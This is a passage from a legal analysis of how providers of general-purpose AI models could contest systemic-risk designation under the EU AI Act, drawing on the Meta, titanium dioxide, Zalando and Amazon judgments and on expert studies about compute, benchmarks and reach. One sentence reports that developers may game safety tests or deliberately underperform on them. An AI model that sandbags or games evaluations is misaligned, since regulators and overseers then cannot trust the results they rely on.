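Meta also argued that Messenger was not an important gateway for businesses to reach consumers because it carried at most 5 percent of communications between them in the European Economic Area. The court accepted that such a figure could be relevant, but Meta had calculated it using a method from competition law without explaining why that method suited a rebuttal. Messenger also had far more business users than the threshold of 10,000.

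Meta also cited a figure that 73 percent of users had more than one messaging service, but this covered only Germany in 2021, and Meta had no data on how much time people spent on each service. Meta pointed out that businesses and consumers had 67 million conversations a day by email in 2020, compared with at most 5 million on Messenger. The court considered email and Messenger too different to compare, because email users can write to customers of any provider, while Messenger users can reach only each other.

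Meta then argued that only consumers can start a conversation with a business on Messenger. The court held that a service can be a gateway even if businesses cannot make the first contact. It also refused to consider a document that Meta first submitted in court, because a company must give its rebuttal evidence to the Commission. The same rule is likely to apply to AI providers, since Article 52(2) also requires them to present their arguments with the notification. A provider has at most two weeks to do this, so it should start testing and forecasting well before the deadline.

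Comparing Messenger with competitors did not help Meta either. The Commission had accepted rebuttals for Gmail and Outlook, but Meta compared only user numbers, not the circumstances in which the services operated. An AI provider would find such a comparison even harder, because the Commission does not have to publish its decisions accepting rebuttals.

Finally, Meta complained that the decision cited evidence that it had not been able to comment on. The court held that the Commission had to hear Meta on all the facts and law behind the decision, even though the DMA's article on hearings does not mention this type of decision. But the Commission had already discussed the relevant points with Meta, and the new sources only supported them. An AI provider can cite this part of the judgment if the Commission rejects its rebuttal based on tests the provider has never seen.

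### Meta v Commission: Marketplace

Marketplace could be on the Commission's list only if businesses used it to offer goods or services to consumers. Meta did not officially identify such users, so the Commission relied on "power sellers", a label Meta had used internally for people who had posted at least 28 listings in a month, with at least 80 percent of their listings in the same category. There were more than 100,000 power sellers in each year from 2020 to 2022.

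On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited users to 20 listings a month in each category of items, and to five a month in the categories for vehicles, car parts and property. After that, nobody could qualify as a power seller. Meta had announced the change in its notification, and it told the Commission on 3 August that the limits were in force.

In its decision, the Commission said it had to consider information from the last three financial years, so changes made in 2023 had no bearing on what kind of service Marketplace was. The court found this to be an error of law. The DMA uses a three-year period to establish whether a company's position is entrenched, but it sets no such period for classifying a service. The Commission therefore had to classify Marketplace on the facts at the time of its decision. At the hearing, the Commission accepted that the 2023 changes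 were relevant.

An error of this kind leads to annulment only if it could have affected the outcome. The Commission argued that this one could not have, because the decision had taken the new limits into account anyway. The court therefore examined the decision's reasoning on the limits and found it inadequate. The Commission had written that people with 20 listings a month "could still be considered business users depending on the factual circumstances", without specifying those circumstances. It had also described the limits as future changes, although Meta had already introduced them. Most importantly, it had not explained how Marketplace still had business users when nobody could meet the test the Commission had chosen.

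In court, the Commission offered better explanations, namely that a user could still post 240 listings a year in one category and that a single listing could advertise many items. Neither point was in the decision, so they could not correct its flaws.

Meta won on Marketplace because the Commission had used the wrong time frame and explained its decision badly, not because Meta had met the rebuttal standard. The court did not rule on Meta's rebuttal arguments for the service or on whether businesses were still using it. Either side could appeal on points of law until about mid-August 2026, and it is unclear whether either did.

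The Commission says in its guidelines that it will assess whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". But a provider may have to notify before training starts, and the decision could come many months later. If competitors release much stronger models in the meantime, the Marketplace ruling suggests that the Commission must take them into account, because Article 52 sets no earlier reference date.

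The Commission could answer that the Marketplace ruling was about how to classify a service, whereas a company must submit its rebuttal evidence with the notification. That distinction is harder to maintain under the AI Act, because a model's capabilities determine both its classification and whether the rebuttal succeeds. A provider should therefore send the Commission new results as they appear, as Meta did when it reported its new limits.

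### A weak model with few users

Suppose a provider expects its language model to stay below the compute threshold, but further training takes it to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider notifies the Commission and makes two arguments. The model averages 41 percent on a set of science, coding and reasoning tests, while the leading models average 86 percent. It also has only 2,000 business users and 150,000 registered end-users in the EU.

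The guidelines expressly allow this kind of benchmark argument, and it could succeed because it directly addresses the capabilities that the law presumes and the model is only slightly above the threshold. The Messenger ruling shows that narrow or outdated tests, or unexplained figures, could weaken it. The provider should also include tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a model with a low average score may still match the best models in one area. The AI Act does not specify whether one such area is enough for high-impact capabilities, but the Commission would probably say that it is.

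The argument that a model has few users is weak. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach "or" because of foreseeable harm, so having few users rules out only the first. The number of users is not obviously a "specific characteristic" of the model either, since it can rise quickly without any change to the model. Low usage helped Microsoft keep its Edge browser off the DMA list, but the DMA asks whether a service is an important gateway to consumers, which depends much more directly on how many people use it. Annex XIII to the AI Act does count users, but as a criterion for designating models, and having fewer than 10,000 business users creates no presumption in the provider's favour.

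To reject the argument about users, the Commission could refer to the definition and name a foreseeable harm that does not require many users, such as a serious cyberattack. It would need to answer the benchmark argument more fully, explaining what level the most advanced models have reached, how the provider's model compares, and why the provider's results are not convincing. For example, it might find that the provider tested the model without the tools its customers use, and that the average rises to 79 percent with them. Repeating that the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train would not be enough, because that only creates the presumption the provider is contesting.

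The Commission would repeat its mistake in the Marketplace decision if it wrote only that the model "could" match the leading models in some circumstances. It would also do so if the model scored below the level the Commission had set on a benchmark of its own choosing, and the Commission kept the model in the class without explaining why.

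## How closely would judges examine the technical findings?

When the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold, it cannot rely on a presumption and must itself prove that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. If the provider sued, the EU courts would fully review the Commission's facts and its reading of the law, but would accept its expert judgement unless they found a manifest error. A challenge can still succeed under this standard. In 2022, the General Court annulled the classification of a common pigment as a suspected carcinogen because experts had mishandled one calculation about one study, and the Court of Justice upheld the result in 2025.

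### Law, facts and expert judgement

EU judges decide questions of law for themselves, including what "equivalent" means in Article 51 and what "registered business users" means in Annex XIII. They also check the facts in full. If a designation is based on a count of 14,000 business users and the model had only 8,000, the court can find that the number is wrong.

The review is lighter when the Commission has to weigh complex technical evidence. The judges do not replace its assessment with their own, and the applicant has to produce enough evidence to make that assessment implausible. A provider that shows only that another expert would have reached a different conclusion will lose. (Judges have wider powers over fines, which they can change themselves.)

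Commission v Tetra Laval (Case C-12/03 P), decided in 2005, is the main source for what judges still check. Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of carton packaging for drinks, wanted to merge with Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger, predicting that the combined company would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for those machines. The Court of First Instance found the evidence for this prediction inadequate and annulled the decision. The Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had gone beyond their role.

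The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. It held that judges must establish whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes all the information relevant to a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions. It added that the quality of the evidence is particularly important when a prediction depends on an uncertain chain of cause and effect. A test score is also indirect evidence, because it measures a model's performance on a set of exercises, and the Commission must infer from that what the model can do elsewhere.

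The titanium dioxide cases show that judges can also enforce the duty of careful examination without deciding the scientific question. That duty comes from *Technische Universität München*, a case about a microscope.

### The titanium dioxide cases

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paints, medicines and toys. In May 2016 the French health and safety agency, ANSES, proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In September 2017 the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency agreed by consensus on a weaker classification, as a suspected carcinogen. The Commission consulted the public and then adopted the committee's conclusion in a regulation covering certain powders with very small particles.

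Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment asked the General Court to annul the classification. Five member states, the European Parliament, the Council and the chemicals agency supported the Commission in at least one of the three cases, according to the court's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022).

The dispute centred on the Heinrich study, in which rats that inhaled the pigment developed lung tumours. Too much dust can overwhelm the lungs' ability to clear it, and this overload can itself lead to tumours. If the rats' lungs were too heavily overloaded, the study was not a reliable guide to the danger of titanium dioxide. The committee had therefore calculated how much space the particles took up in the lungs and found the overload acceptable.

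That calculation depended on the density of the dust. The committee used the density of individual titanium dioxide particles, but the tiny particles in the study tend to form clumps, which are less dense. If the clumps had half the density the committee assumed, the same mass of dust would fill twice the volume, and the overload could have been much worse than the committee thought.

The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. It held that the committee had not accounted for the clumping and that its finding of an acceptable overload was implausible. The Commission had made the same manifest error by relying on the committee's opinion (the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022)). As a second reason, the General Court held that the law covers only substances with an intrinsic property to cause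 cancer, and that the danger here came from the quantity, size and form of the particles.

France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to overturn the judgment. In her view, the committee had known about the clumping and had still chosen the standard density, so the General Court had merely disagreed with its choice. She accepted that the committee had not explained that choice clearly, but thought a poor explanation did not prove it had ignored a relevant fact.

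The Court of Justice agreed with her about the limits of review but upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that question required a scientific assessment. But the General Court had rightly found that the committee failed to consider all the relevant factors.

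Kila's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025) quotes the main passages. Authorities with wide discretion must be able to show the courts that "they actually exercised their discretion" by considering everything relevant. Nothing in its opinion showed that the committee had considered the clumping when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty did not excuse the committee from considering it or prevent the judges from checking whether it had.

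The law firm Altius' *Titanium dioxide* (2025) describes the permitted review as "negative", meaning that judges may identify an error in a technical assessment but may not determine the correct result. Altius acknowledges that the distinction is subtle, because finding an error often requires considering the same points that determine the right answer. For example, judges who say that particle clumping is relevant to density have already accepted a scientific claim. Their review is easiest to defend when nobody seriously disputes that a factor matters and the only question is whether the experts dealt with it.

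France and the Commission had also argued that the classification rested on all the evidence, so the judges should not have treated one study as decisive. The Court of Justice replied that experts can consider many studies and still give one of them decisive weight. In an AI case, a serious error in an evaluation could therefore lead the court to annul the designation if the Commission's reasoning showed that the evaluation was decisive, even if the Commission had also listed the other Annex XIII criteria.

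The judgment did not establish that the pigment is safe. RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, notes that scientists still disagree about whether the tumours seen in rats could also occur in people. A court could likewise annul the designation of a model that is quite possibly as capable as the Commission believed.

### Annex XIII as evidence

The Annex XIII criteria mix countable facts with matters of judgement, often within a single criterion. No court has yet interpreted the annex, so the division between the two below is an estimate.

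| Criterion | Facts that judges can check in full | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Their number | What the number indicates about capability |
| Training data | Size in tokens | Quality |
| Training compute | Chips used, running time, recorded operations | Assumptions that fill gaps in the records |
| Inputs and outputs | Which types the model handles | The state of the art for each type |
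| Benchmarks and evaluations | Scores, tools provided, number of attempts | Choice of tests, autonomy, adaptability, what the scores show |
| Market impact | Number of registered business users | Whether the model's reach amounts to a high impact |
| End-users | Number registered | How much weight the number deserves |

Even if every number is right, the Commission still has to judge from them as a whole whether the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. It has some guidance from six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models, which its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, published in October 2025. The centre organised the work in close collaboration with the AI Office.

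The studies do not state the Commission's position, so the Commission may depart from their recommendations. But the editors acknowledge that many of the problems "still lack a widely accepted solution", and several studies describe weaknesses in the available methods. If a designation relied on one of these methods and ignored a weakness that the Commission's own outside experts had described, the provider could compare that omission with the committee's silence about clumping.

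#### Compute

Training compute often has to be estimated, even though it looks like the most objective criterion. *Training compute thresholds*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), presents one estimation method based on hardware and another based on the number of parameters. It discusses the limits of both and the need for standard methods.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved in practice, and the training time. Suppose a developer used 4,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 60 days. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, training took about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 50 percent, it took about 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

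A common version of the parameter method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Judges can fully check the number of chips, but they would probably defer more to the Commission on an assumed utilisation rate. A provider with complete logs can replace the assumed rate with the actual one, and should do so before the Commission decides.

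#### Benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining several benchmarks into one measure of general capability. They use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few factors behind most of the variation in scores. In earlier research they cite, three factors explained 97 percent of the variation. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its combined score reached a threshold based on a reference model. They consider this approach potentially more robust than measuring compute, partly because compute does not reflect the quality of the training data.

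They also acknowledge that researchers have not fully shown how to interpret the combined measure, and that the available models and benchmarks keep changing. They say simple indicators for choosing benchmarks, such as citation counts, can be arbitrary and "prone to cherry-picking", and they recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and reference models every six months.

Their worked example uses four benchmarks, more than 30 models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, though they leave the choice to the authorities. In a real designation, that choice would be partly a question of law, because Article 3(64) requires a comparison with "the most advanced models". GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now far behind the leading models. If the Commission still used it as the reference in 2027, the provider could argue that the Commission had applied the wrong legal test, and the court would not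 defer to the Commission on that point.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that capability tests are not enough, because a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk and a weaker one can still behave dangerously or be easy to misuse. Vanschoren would therefore also use safety benchmarks, which look for harmful outputs and behaviour. These benchmarks are less mature: many cover only narrow topics, many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable, and tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Developers may also game the tests or deliberately underperform on them. Vanschoren concludes that no single method is sufficient.

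This broader approach could create a legal problem for the Commission. Annex XIII refers to "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model", and a tendency to give biased or harmful answers is arguably not a capability. If the Commission designated a mediocre model mainly because it failed safety tests, the provider could argue that the designation was unlawful. The Commission could answer that the ability to carry out a harmful task is itself a capability. That argument works for a model that can plan a cyberattack, but much less well for one that repeats stereotypes.

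#### Reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. To count them, the Commission would have to decide how many requests make someone a user and over what period. Counting business customers that connect to the model through an application programming interface can greatly understate its reach, because each customer may serve thousands of people. Download figures, search volumes and other public data are inadequate, and surveys do not work well because most people do not know which model they are using. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the figures have to come from the companies that make the models available.

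One study suggests that reach might count as a relevant factor only when a model has millions of users, whereas Annex XIII presumes a high market impact when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The figures measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a provider with 11,000 business users, most of whom had tried the model only once, could use the study to argue that the presumption is weak evidence that its model has as much impact as the largest models.

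Röttger and colleagues also argue that widespread use creates risks, mainly from bias, even if a model is far from the technological frontier. A provider could use this point to challenge a designation based only on reach, because the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The Commission would reply that Article 51 also allows a designation for equivalent impact, and that Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to capability. The Commission has the better argument, but the court would decide the point without deferring to it.

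#### Autonomy

Autonomy is probably the criterion that depends most on judgement. The European Commission describes its views on regulating AI agents as "only preliminary at this stage", and the AI Office is still gathering advice on how to conduct thorough evaluations. On 27 November 2026, the Commission published a *Call for participants* inviting experts to a workshop on giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents. The workshop's questions include what access evaluators need, for how long, and who is qualified to do the work.

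### A designation based on two tests

Suppose a language model took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The AI Office finds that it scores 81 percent on a public programming benchmark, compared with 84 percent for the best rival. In a second test, the model breaks into 9 of 20 simulated computer networks without human help, while the rival breaks into 11. The Commission concludes that the model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models and designates it.

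The provider had told the Commission that about a third of the benchmark's tasks were in the model's training data, and that the model scored only 58 percent on new tasks of the same kind. If the decision and the file contain nothing about this, the provider has an excellent argument. As in the titanium dioxide cases, the experts would have ignored a factor that plainly affects the reliability of their main evidence. The provider only needs to show that the Commission did not deal with the problem. It should not ask the court to find that 58 percent is the correct score, because that would invite the judges to make a scientific assessment.

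The Commission could protect itself by explaining why the leaked tasks did not matter, for example because the rival had also seen them. The provider would then have to show that this explanation was implausible, which is much harder.

The provider could also attack the comparison in the hacking test. If the AI Office gave the model ten attempts at each network and the rival only one, the results are not comparable. That is mostly a question of fact, which judges can understand without technical training. The small number of networks is a further weakness, because 9 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate between about 26 and 66 percent. The courts do not require a fixed level of statistical certainty, so the small sample might not be enough on its own, but the Commission should at least have acknowledged it.

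Another promising argument is that the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the AI Office also tested the model on science questions, where it scored 52 percent and the rival 88, and the decision left this out. Under Tetra Laval, the evidence must include all the relevant information, and Recital 111 requires an overall assessment. The Commission might answer that an advanced hacking capability is enough by itself. The judges would have to decide whether the law allows a designation on that basis, because if it does, the science score matters much less.

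The provider should also check whether models much stronger than the rival appeared before the Commission's decision, because they would make the comparison outdated. Judges would give the Commission little deference on this argument, since it combines a simple fact with a question of law.

Other arguments are much weaker. An expert report that weighs the two tests differently would show only that experts disagree. A general complaint that benchmarks are immature would probably fail too, because the legislature told the Commission to use them. If the decision convincingly explains that either test would have justified the designation, the provider has to successfully challenge both.

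### Is deference justified?

Ćapeta gave the main argument for restraint: "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists." In her view, the legislature had made the Commission the final interpreter of uncertain scientific data about chemicals. She would have let the judges annul the Commission's choice of density only if it was "scientifically impossible" or the experts had not examined the relevant factors objectively.

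The same argument applies to AI. The Commission can test models and consult its scientific panel. The General Court has no technical staff or laboratory, and although it can appoint an expert, it rarely does. The Commission may also have to act before researchers agree on how to measure a dangerous capability. If any methodological dispute could overturn a designation, a company with a large legal budget could almost always find one. The campaign group foodwatch's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* makes a similar criticism of the 2025 judgment, calling it contradictory because the Court of Justice found that the General Court had exceeded its powers but still upheld the annulment. It also predicts more industry challenges.

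Lawyers for industry welcomed the same judgment. Mayer Brown (2025), which represented an industry association in the appeals, reads it as confirming that factual complexity does not prevent judicial review. Kila, of the law firm Fieldfisher, argues that almost no applicant could prove that a choice was scientifically impossible, so Ćapeta's standard would have made review largely ineffective. The Court of Justice did not comment on that standard.

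Another reason for closer review of AI designations is that the Commission can make them on its own initiative, without the steps that preceded the titanium dioxide classification. Those steps were a national proposal, an opinion that an expert committee adopted by consensus, and a public consultation. Deference makes most sense when the decision-maker has used its expertise, and judges would have less evidence of that if the Commission designated a model without advice from the scientific panel.

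Because the field is immature, a provider can argue that the Commission has no established science to which judges should defer. But without an accepted method for measuring autonomy, the provider would also struggle to prove that the Commission's method was manifestly wrong. The Court of Justice partly resolves this by letting the Commission choose among disputed methods, provided it addresses their known weaknesses and explains its choice. Judges would probably take the same approach to AI models. A provider would then have a realistic chance against a hurried or poorly explained designation, but little chance against a careful one, even if many experts disagreed with it.

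## Can the company attack the compute threshold itself?

A provider can argue that the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is unlawful, but only when challenging a decision that applies it, and the argument would probably fail. The closest precedents concern the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the Digital Services Act (DSA). Zalando and Amazon both challenged that threshold and lost in 2025. TikTok won a case the same year on the narrower argument that the Commission had set out a counting method in the wrong kind of legal act.

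### Suing against the Act directly

The AI Act is legislation, so the Treaty's route for challenging regulatory acts does not apply to it. To have Article 51 annulled, a company would have to show that the article concerns it directly and individually. But the compute presumption applies to every developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, now or in the future, and under the Plaumann test, belonging to such an open class does not make a company individually concerned.

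Exceptions are rare. In Codorníu (Case C-309/89), a Spanish winemaker successfully challenged a regulation that reserved the word "crémant" for certain sparkling wines from France and Luxembourg. The company had long owned a trade mark containing the word, and the regulation stopped it from using the mark. The compute threshold does not take a comparable right away from any AI developer. Another obstacle is that the deadline for challenging the Act, published in July 2024, passed that autumn.

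### The plea of illegality

Article 277 TFEU offers a way round both obstacles. In a case against a decision, the applicant may argue that the general rule behind it is unlawful, even if the deadline for challenging the rule has passed. If this plea of illegality succeeds, the court leaves the rule in force but treats it as inapplicable in that case, and annuls the decision because it has lost its basis.

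Even if the company succeeded in removing the presumption, its model would still belong to the systemic-risk class if it had high-impact capabilities, but the Commission would have to prove that it did.

A company cannot use Article 277 to start a case, so a provider whose model entered the class automatically must first obtain a decision it can challenge. The simplest way is to file a rebuttal and, if it is rejected, challenge the rejection. The provider could also dispute the threshold in a national lawsuit and ask the judge to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The TWD rule would not prevent this, because the provider never had a clear right to challenge the Act directly.

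The rule must also be the legal basis of the decision or have a "direct legal connection" with it, as the General Court (2025) explained in Amazon's case. The Commission argued that Amazon's plea failed this test because it had designated Amazon's store under Article 33(4) DSA, which Amazon did not attack, and because Amazon's real target was the duties in Articles 34 to 43. The court held the plea admissible because the designation applied the user threshold in Article 33(1) and would necessarily fall if that provision was unlawful. Amazon could therefore argue that the threshold was unlawful because it imposed those duties on marketplaces.

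In Apple's case under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), by contrast, the General Court refused to consider a plea against a single interoperability duty. An AI provider should therefore challenge the threshold that brings its model under Article 55, rather than the Article 55 duties alone. Even that challenge may become harder, because the Commission has appealed the Amazon ruling (Case C-47/26 P) despite winning the case. It argues that the judges should not have allowed the plea of illegality, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

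Which rules an AI provider can attack depends on the decision it receives. The table applies the test from Amazon and is an estimate.

| Decision | Plea against the compute presumption | Other rules the provider could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected rebuttal, Article 52(3) | Probably admissible | The burden of proof in Article 52 |
| Designation after a failure to notify, Article 52(1) | Admissible if the decision relies on training compute | The duty to notify |
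| Designation on the Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) | Probably inadmissible | Article 51(1)(b) and Annex XIII, including its presumption about 10,000 business users |

A designation under Article 52(4) does not depend on the compute presumption, so it would remain valid even if the presumption were unlawful. Annex XIII lists training compute as one piece of evidence, without a threshold. A provider could link the designation to the presumption only if the Commission had reasoned from the threshold, for instance by writing that a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP matched the leading models because it had almost reached 10²⁵.

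### Zalando v Commission

The German fashion retailer Zalando was the first platform to challenge its designation under the DSA, according to Kroet (2025), in *Online retailer Zalando bound by strictest EU platform rules*. Its website sells Zalando's own stock and, through its "Partner Programme", goods from outside sellers. Only the Partner Programme is an online platform under the DSA, because it is the only part of the site that stores information provided by others. Zalando estimated from the value of the partners' sales that around 30 million people a month saw that information. The Commission counted all 83 million users of the site.

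The General Court ruled for the Commission on 3 September 2025 (Case T-348/23). Zalando could not tell which users had seen its partners' information, so the Commission could treat all users as exposed to it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, they shared a product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando also argued that it was not an intermediary for the partners because it edits their descriptions and pictures, but the court found that the information still came at least partly from the partners.

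Zalando also made a plea of illegality against Article 33(1) and (4) DSA, according to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*. One complaint was about legal certainty. The DSA allows the Commission to set a method for counting users in a delegated act, but Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had not done so by March 2025, and companies counted in different ways. Zalando objected to "the absence of a clear and consistent methodology" and called the result unequal treatment.

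*Zalando v Commission* (2025), an analysis by the law firm A&L Goodbody, reports that the court found legal certainty requires clear and precise rules, but not the removal of all doubt. The DSA leaves each provider to choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its users. The missing delegated act did not make the threshold unlawful, nor did the fact that the DMA has more detailed counting rules. Many of Zalando's complaints about how other platforms counted their users pointed to those platforms' failure to comply with the DSA, not to a flaw in it.

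The court also rejected the plea on proportionality. It found that the number of users was not a manifestly inappropriate criterion, because a marketplace of that size can bring dangerous or illegal goods to a significant part of the EU's population.

Zalando has appealed (Case C-724/25 P). Its six grounds include claims that the General Court reversed the burden of proof and undermined legal certainty, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

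### Amazon v Commission

In Case T-367/23, Amazon argued only that the rules were unlawful. It did not dispute its user numbers, and had itself published that its store had more than 45 million monthly users. A German e-commerce association supported Amazon, while the Parliament, the Council and the European consumer organisation BEUC supported the Commission. The General Court dismissed the action on 19 November 2025.

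Amazon's main plea relied on the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The General Court agreed that the threshold restricts this freedom, because the duties it triggers, such as risk assessments and independent audits, can be expensive and force a company to reorganise its work. But the legislature has broad discretion over complex political, economic and social choices, so the court would intervene only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate".

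Amazon argued that marketplaces cannot cause systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not depend on one another in a way that lets one failure spread. The court answered that the DSA is about risks to society from services that reach much of the population. It also noted that Amazon's own terms ban deceptive, political and discriminatory advertisements, which suggested that such content could appear in its store. The court added that harm could still occur even if checks had been effective so far.

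Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026) accepts that the judgment moves away from a narrow idea of contagion, but disputes that it makes thinking about financial risk irrelevant to the DSA.

Amazon also proposed milder rules, such as qualitative criteria or a rebuttable presumption like the DMA's. The court held that a law is not unlawful merely because a less restrictive option exists. Assessing platforms individually would also have taken the Commission longer and cost it more. Amazon criticised the Commission's estimate of what the rules would cost companies, but the legislature does not always need an impact assessment and is not bound by one. Amazon had provided no estimate of what changing its IT systems would cost.

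Amazon's property plea failed because the duties are administrative burdens and Amazon still owns its store. On equal treatment, Amazon compared itself with social networks, smaller marketplaces and retailers that sell only their own goods. The court looked only for distinctions that were arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate, and found none. Retailers know what they publish on their sites, whereas several million outside sellers use Amazon's, and smaller marketplaces expose fewer people to illegal goods.

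Two other pleas concerned particular duties. One such duty requires Amazon to offer a version of its product recommendations that does not use profiling. The court accepted that this restricts Amazon's commercial expression, but found the restriction justified because it gives customers a choice and Amazon can still offer profiled recommendations.

Amazon must also publish a register of advertisements and give researchers access to data. These duties interfere with confidentiality, which the Charter protects as part of private life. The court applied a stricter test here, asking whether the interference was limited to what was strictly necessary. The court found that it was, partly because the register does not reveal how successful an advertisement was and because researchers must show they can keep confidential data secure.

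Amazon has also appealed (Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). It still argues that its store only enables the sale of goods and does not amplify opinions (Pingen (2025), in *GC*). Technius, which operates Stripchat, made similar pleas about equal treatment and legal certainty and also lost.

### From 45 million users to 10²⁵ operations

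A plea on legal certainty would be difficult, because the threshold is a fixed number, 10²⁵, and a provider knows its own training runs better than Zalando knew what its visitors had seen. Some questions about counting remain, such as how to estimate missing records. But after the Zalando judgment, a court would probably expect the provider to choose a reliable method that does not underestimate the total.

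The proportionality plea is stronger, because compute is only a proxy for capability. The number of users directly measures a platform's reach, which was the legislature's concern when it wrote the DSA. Training compute is not harmful in itself and does not reflect how efficiently a developer used it. A model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 may be far weaker than one trained with the same amount in 2026. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered a combined benchmark score potentially more robust.

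The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is also closer to Amazon's idea of contagion, because it requires that the risk can spread through products built on the model. A court therefore could not simply repeat that a large audience creates a risk.

The Commission would reply that the legislature used compute only to create a presumption, which a provider can rebut. That option is close to the milder alternative that Amazon wanted, and a court that upheld the DSA's absolute threshold is unlikely to reject a rebuttable one. Compute is also more practical than benchmarks because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. Under the Amazon judgment, the compute threshold would not be manifestly inappropriate just because a better measure existed.

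A provider might argue that the Commission accepts rebuttals so rarely that the presumption is absolute in practice. That argument would work better against the Commission's rejection of the provider's own rebuttal, because judges would be more willing to interpret Article 52 generously than to declare the threshold in Article 51 inapplicable.

Equal treatment is a weaker plea. A strong model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP avoids the automatic duties, while a weaker one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ does not. But any numerical threshold has this effect, and the AI Act provides a way to correct both results, since the Commission can designate the first model and the provider of the second can file a rebuttal.

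The Article 55 duties clearly restrict the freedom to conduct a business by the standard the court used in Amazon. A provider should give the court figures for the cost of testing, security and incident reporting, since Amazon's lack of figures counted against it. Even high costs may be justified, because the Amazon judgment relied on consumer protection, and public safety is at least as strong a reason.

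A plea based on the right to property would fail, as Amazon's did. A plea based on freedom of expression would be weaker than Amazon's because Article 55 does not prescribe what a model's answers must look like. A confidentiality plea would also be weaker because providers send their incident reports to the authorities and do not have to publish them.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not contain Chapter V, so the impact assessment that accompanied it cannot have justified the threshold. In 2006, in Spain v Council (Case C-310/04), the Court of Justice annulled new rules on cotton subsidies because the Council could not show that it had considered all the growers' labour costs or the effect on companies that process raw cotton. An AI provider could also demand similar evidence for the choice of 10²⁵. It would still have to overcome Amazon, under which the lack of an impact assessment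 is not enough, and Recital 111, which explains that training compute is one of the relevant approximations of capability.

### Moving the threshold by delegated act

The Commission can update the compute threshold under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, and amend the Annex XIII criteria under Article 52(4), only by delegated act. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, and the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months.

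The Commission can correct the threshold as technology changes, which makes the threshold easier to defend. If the Commission leaves an outdated threshold in place, a provider probably can't use progress since 2024 to show that the original choice of 10²⁵ was unlawful. EU judges assess the legislature's predictions on the information it had when it adopted the law, as the Court of Justice held in Jippes (Case C-189/01), a 2001 case about a ban on vaccinating animals against foot-and-mouth disease.

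The provider could instead claim that the Commission has neglected its duty to update the threshold. In Sweden v Commission (Case T-521/14), the General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. But the law in that case set a deadline, and Article 51(3) does not. Sweden also did not have to prove standing, because it is a member state. A company would have to, and would find it hard to show that it was entitled to demand a rule that applies to everyone.

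If the Commission changes the threshold, providers may be able to sue without waiting for a designation decision. A delegated act is a regulatory act, and a lower threshold would impose duties without any further measure. For example, if the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP because training had become more efficient, the provider of a model trained with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could probably challenge the delegated act directly, without proving individual concern. It could argue that the new threshold did not reflect the state of the art and that the Commission had therefore exceeded its power. If the provider missed the two-month deadline for that challenge, the TWD rule would normally prevent it from raising a plea of illegality against the threshold later.

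### TikTok v Commission

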